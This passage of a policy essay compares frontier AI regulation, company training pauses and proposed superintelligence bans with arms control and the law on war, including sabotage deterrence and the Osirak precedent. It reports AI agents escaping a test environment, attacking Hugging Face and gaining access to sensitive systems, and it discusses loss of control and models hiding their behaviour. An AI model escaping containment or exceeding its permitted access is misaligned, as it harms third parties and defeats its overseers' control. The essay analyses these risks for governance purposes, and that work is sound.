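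In the inspection formula, *d* is therefore close to zero for military software. Several governments are investing heavily in the technology, so a possession ban cannot rely on low demand. The chemical treaty's test of purpose does not solve the problem either. It works for chlorine partly because a chlorine bomb is easy to recognise, but an army can store targeting software on the same computers as its payroll.

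Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion through openness without setting limits. Governments could explain how they test autonomous systems or give notice before deploying them near a border. Rules on physical objects are easier to check. Inspectors can count launchers or see whether a border gun has a switch that requires an operator, but they cannot be sure that no one will bypass the switch later.

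### Whether such rules could replace limits on going to war

If no state could prepare for war, limits on going to war would be unnecessary, because a country without weapons cannot invade anyone. But a government that expects an attack will not disarm, so governments need some confidence in those limits before they give up their weapons.

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 imposed disarmament on Germany alone. It limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned German tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, then openly announced its rearmament in 1935. The other powers did little but protest, even though Germany was not yet ready for a major war. Germany's breach of the limits gave them more than four years' warning, which a ban on war alone would not have done. But like the Kellogg–Briand Pact, the limits failed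 largely because other countries did not enforce them.

Europe's rules on military exercises gave a shorter warning in 2022. The Vienna Document, a political agreement among European and North American states, commits governments to announce large exercises in advance and answer questions about unusual troop movements. That February, Ukraine asked Russia to explain the more than 100,000 troops near its border. Russia did not answer and invaded later that month.

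Bans on possession can give governments a pretext for war. In 2003 the United States and Britain justified their invasion of Iraq mainly by claiming that it had kept chemical and biological weapons that the Security Council had ordered it to give up. Inspectors had found no stockpiles before the invasion, and American search teams found none afterwards. Russia has accused Ukraine of hosting American biological weapons laboratories, and in 2022 it took that claim to the Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention. Only China voted with it. The defence of the 2026 attack on Iran relied partly on the country's nuclear programme.

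If any government may attack to enforce a ban on possessing a weapon, each new ban creates another possible reason for war. The danger would be greater with AI, because nobody could prove that a suspected program did not exist. A ban on dangerous military software would therefore need a rule that suspicion of a breach does not give other states a right to use force.

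## Rules on how frontier AI is developed and on whether it is

Frontier AI models are mostly commercial products, and neither the law on going to war nor the law on conduct in war governs how companies build them in peacetime. Comparing their regulation with the law on war is therefore an analogy, in which the counterpart of a limit on starting a war can be a limit on starting to train a model or on continuing to train it.

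No well-known author seems to draw the analogy in this form. Two works come close, but both are about weapons. Lubin argues that the law on war neglects peacetime development, and Regan and Davidovic's *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* applies just-war principles to military preparation.

### Rules on how companies develop AI

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. It can also require a company to withdraw a model. But companies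 don't need the Commission's permission to train a model. The Act mainly covers models that companies offer on the European market, so a company could train a dangerous model for internal use and the Act would largely not apply.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, and said some of its internal rules go further than the law.

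The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Each company promises internal controls during training and release, a team to check them, an outside evaluator and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, so companies can choose evaluators who suit them. A new federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI in early 2027.

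The US government has also stopped companies from releasing models they had already built. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that earlier in 2026 the government cited national security to block new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both companies complied until the government reversed the orders.

### Company pauses

Limits on developing AI have come mainly from the companies themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes early company policies that provided for halting development if safeguards proved inadequate. Anthropic made the best-known pledge of this kind in 2023 but dropped it in February 2026. It now makes no promise to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. A limit with that exception will rarely restrain a company in a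 close race.

OpenAI has stopped training for short periods. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs. It also told staff to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm.

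OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after more reports of agents gaining access to sensitive systems. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also mentions its decision to hold back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But its *Securing our frontier model training environment* indicates that frontier training was resuming by 23 October.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes a more general limit. Companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal would require the argument earlier, during training.

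According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run. Training would also stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. These rules are useful, but everyone with a veto would work for the company that wants to train the model. In nuclear power, a government regulator typically examines the operator's case. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

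On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying "We would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. Before crossing each agreed threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

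To place such thresholds, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* points, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but companies would have to agree on the test text and how to divide it into units. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone would miss some of the most dangerous progress.

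OpenAI takes a similar position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems carry out the research that produces their successors. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version until it is safe. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports OpenAI as saying that the international standards it wants would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements. OpenAI accepts that companies should not build some systems yet, but those standards would not by themselves let anyone else stop a company from building them.

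### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, published a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Stuart Russell, another signatory, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense". In Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, he describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

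The statement has no more legal force than a petition, but campaigners have since made more specific demands. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* repeats the statement's two conditions and adds independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the Future of Life Institute's president, asked every country to require a licence before development and before release, and to halt recursive self-improvement. He was responding to a week at the United Nations in which 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

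Several groups have drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, wrote a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, and track AI chips to verify compliance. No government has adopted either draft.

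At the end of 2026, Europe and California have binding rules on how companies develop frontier AI, but the only limits on whether they develop it are proposals and companies' own decisions. The law on war was similar in 1914, when states had binding rules on how they fought but few on whether they could go to war.

### How far the analogy holds

The analogy fits best where developers compete. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign the request, but he said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down without appearing to collude, The Standard reports. That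 is difficult because rivals who agree to delay a product may be breaking competition law.

In the repeated-game model, each side holds back because it fears what its rival will do in later rounds. A developer that expects superintelligence to give it a permanent lead has no reason to fear them. Voluntary restraint on developing AI is therefore even less stable than restraint on using gas was, since a side that used gas could seldom expect it to end the war.

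The analogy also holds if careful development can still end in disaster. OpenAI warns that people might struggle to control a system far beyond human understanding even if its designers had made it follow human intentions. In that case, conduct rules remove only part of the danger, and the number of projects also matters. Suppose five projects each carry an independent 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. If safety rules halve the risk per project but reassure governments enough to allow fifteen projects, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14 per cent. The same calculation applies to wars that become cleaner but more frequent. The figures are invented, and there is no evidence yet that safety rules encourage more projects.

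The analogy is much weaker on what counts as starting. An invasion usually has a clear first act, but AI development consists of many training runs that build on earlier ones, and no single run obviously crosses a line. A limit on computing power would draw one, though MIRI's team describes the numbers in its draft as guesses. A fixed limit also becomes less strict as methods improve. If researchers halve the computing power that a given ability requires each year, a system that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years.

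AI also brings benefits that war does not. It may help to find medical treatments, so delaying its development can lead to deaths as well as prevent them. The UN Charter therefore forbids force unless an exception applies, while nearly all AI law permits development unless a specific rule forbids it. The 2025 statement would instead forbid development of one kind of system by default.

A rule on how AI is developed can also amount to a ban. For example, a rule might require developers to be able to monitor every model they train. If nobody can monitor a superintelligent system, obeying that rule means not building one. The law on how wars are fought can ban a weapon in the same way, but it does not ban going to war.

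Lauterpacht's argument for equal application holds despite these differences. A company that trained a model illegally should still have to protect it from theft and report an escape. If illegal training already carried the maximum penalty, the company would have nothing more to lose by hiding an accident, so a ban would need separate penalties for bad conduct.

### Conduct rules alone or a ban on some systems

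Regulators can enforce conduct rules now, without first agreeing on what superintelligence is. Those rules also improve with experience, much of which comes from building and testing models. OpenAI, for example, tightened its security because agents had escaped during a test. A country that banned advanced development would lose some of this knowledge, while less careful developers elsewhere might continue. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, object that armed forces want the very abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a voluntary pause. They expect each side to continue in secret because no one can verify that the other has stopped.

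Supporters of a ban reply that safety testing assumes someone can act on the results. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that a superintelligent system would be an agent with its own objectives rather than a tool, and that research into controlling AI is falling behind research into making it more capable. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti 2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning. Rules on conduct in war work partly because a breach can lead to retaliation, trials or compensation. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be no one able to impose any of these.

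Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million, and that calculations put the risk lower. Nobody can do such a calculation for superintelligence. Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from almost nothing to well over half, and they are opinions rather than results of an agreed method.

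This uncertainty is a good reason to delay building the most capable systems, but not to ban them permanently. The 2025 statement avoids a permanent ban by setting conditions for ending it. However, a few determined dissenters could prevent "broad scientific consensus" for decades, and the statement does not specify who would decide that consensus exists. A better condition would be specific evidence, such as proof that outside evaluators can detect when a model hides what it is doing. For models whose failures developers can contain and correct, conduct rules with independent inspection are probably enough. If developers cannot show that they would notice a failure, a public authority should be able to refuse permission to train the model. OpenAI's November proposal differs mainly in who makes that decision.

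### Sabotage as deterrence

A ban needs a way to deal with a state that ignores it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Time* in 2023 that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will threaten such attacks even without a ban. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

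Their argument begins with a state that races towards superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they will try to stop the project. They could begin with espionage, then covertly corrupt the training data or make chips fail, as the Stuxnet computer worm secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power, then strike it with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A state that expects its rivals to respond this way has little reason to race.

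Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a description of what states will do, and call missile strikes "likely unnecessary". They want governments to make the stages of escalation clear, leave data centres vulnerable, build them far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They see the standoff as a temporary measure that gives states time to agree on verification.

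In the bargaining model, a rival might attack early because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose B now has a 0.4 chance of winning a war against A and would lose 0.15 by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to B. After A builds a superintelligence, B's chance will fall to 0.05. A will then expect 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 from war, so it will leave B no more than 0.20 in a settlement. If B cares mainly about the long run, it does better by fighting now, unless A can credibly promise not to build the system. Inspectors who verify that promise would therefore also reduce the risk of war.

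*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising because it would slow both sides, but warns of military escalation and expects sabotage to delay AI rather than stop it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable". MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the likelihood and stability of a deterrence regime as research questions.

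Nuclear deterrence also differs from MAIM in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to respond after a visible attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike before the danger appears, based on intelligence about software. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that any rival's belief that a project is too dangerous is enough to trigger sabotage.

Under the condition for an automated response, *pL* > (1 − *p*)*M*, a frightened government might demand very little evidence before attacking. Here *p* is the probability that the suspected project is real, *L* the loss that destroying it would prevent, and *M* the harm done by attacking by mistake, so an attack is worthwhile on average if *p* > *M*/(*L* + *M*). If leaders think superintelligence would be 10,000 times worse than a mistaken strike, the condition is met once *p* exceeds about 0.01 per cent, as it would for any country with a large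 data centre.

Building data centres in remote places would reduce deaths in a strike, but it would also remove one reason not to strike. A rival might hesitate to bomb a data centre in the suburbs of a large city but feel much freer to bomb one in a desert.

### Osirak and the law on preventive attack

Training a model is not an armed attack, however dangerous the model may become, so Article 51 of the UN Charter gives other states no right to bomb a data centre. A preventive attack targets a danger that may appear years later or never, so even the rule allowing self-defence against imminent attacks does not cover it. The doctrine of necessity can excuse a breach of international law committed to avert a grave and imminent peril, but it does not excuse aggression. Covert sabotage is harder to classify because it may violate a state's sovereignty without being serious enough to count as an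 armed attack.

The clearest precedent is Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor on 7 June 1981. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq would have used the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Twelve days later the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously rejected this claim. Resolution 487 (1981) condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and found that Iraq was entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions, and Israel paid no compensation.

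The resolution also called the attack a serious threat to the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel had not, and had accepted inspections that the agency said had worked satisfactorily. If a state can pass its inspections and still be bombed, it has less reason to admit inspectors, and this would also apply to a treaty that let inspectors into data centres.

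Defenders of the Osirak attack point out that without it Iraq might have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to producing weapons material, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret programme. An AI project that was attacked could similarly move to smaller, hidden sites with less oversight.

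The law has since proved hard to enforce. When Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, the Security Council did not condemn it. The Council could authorise force against a dangerous AI project under Article 42 of the UN Charter, but the United States and China, which lead in AI, can each veto that too. An AI treaty could not get around the veto by authorising strikes itself, because it would not bind states outside it, and Article 103 gives the Charter priority over conflicting treaties.

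Most of the plausible penalties do not involve force. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track the most advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Few companies can make these chips, so a state that refused inspection could lose its supply. Aguirre would exclude companies that break basic safety rules from national markets. Both penalties would work slowly, and neither would stop a country that makes its own chips and sells mainly at home. But a mistaken embargo is much easier to reverse than an air strike.

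An AI treaty could also ban attacks on the sites inspected under it. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, through several military crises. A similar promise covering declared data centres would give governments a reason to declare them.
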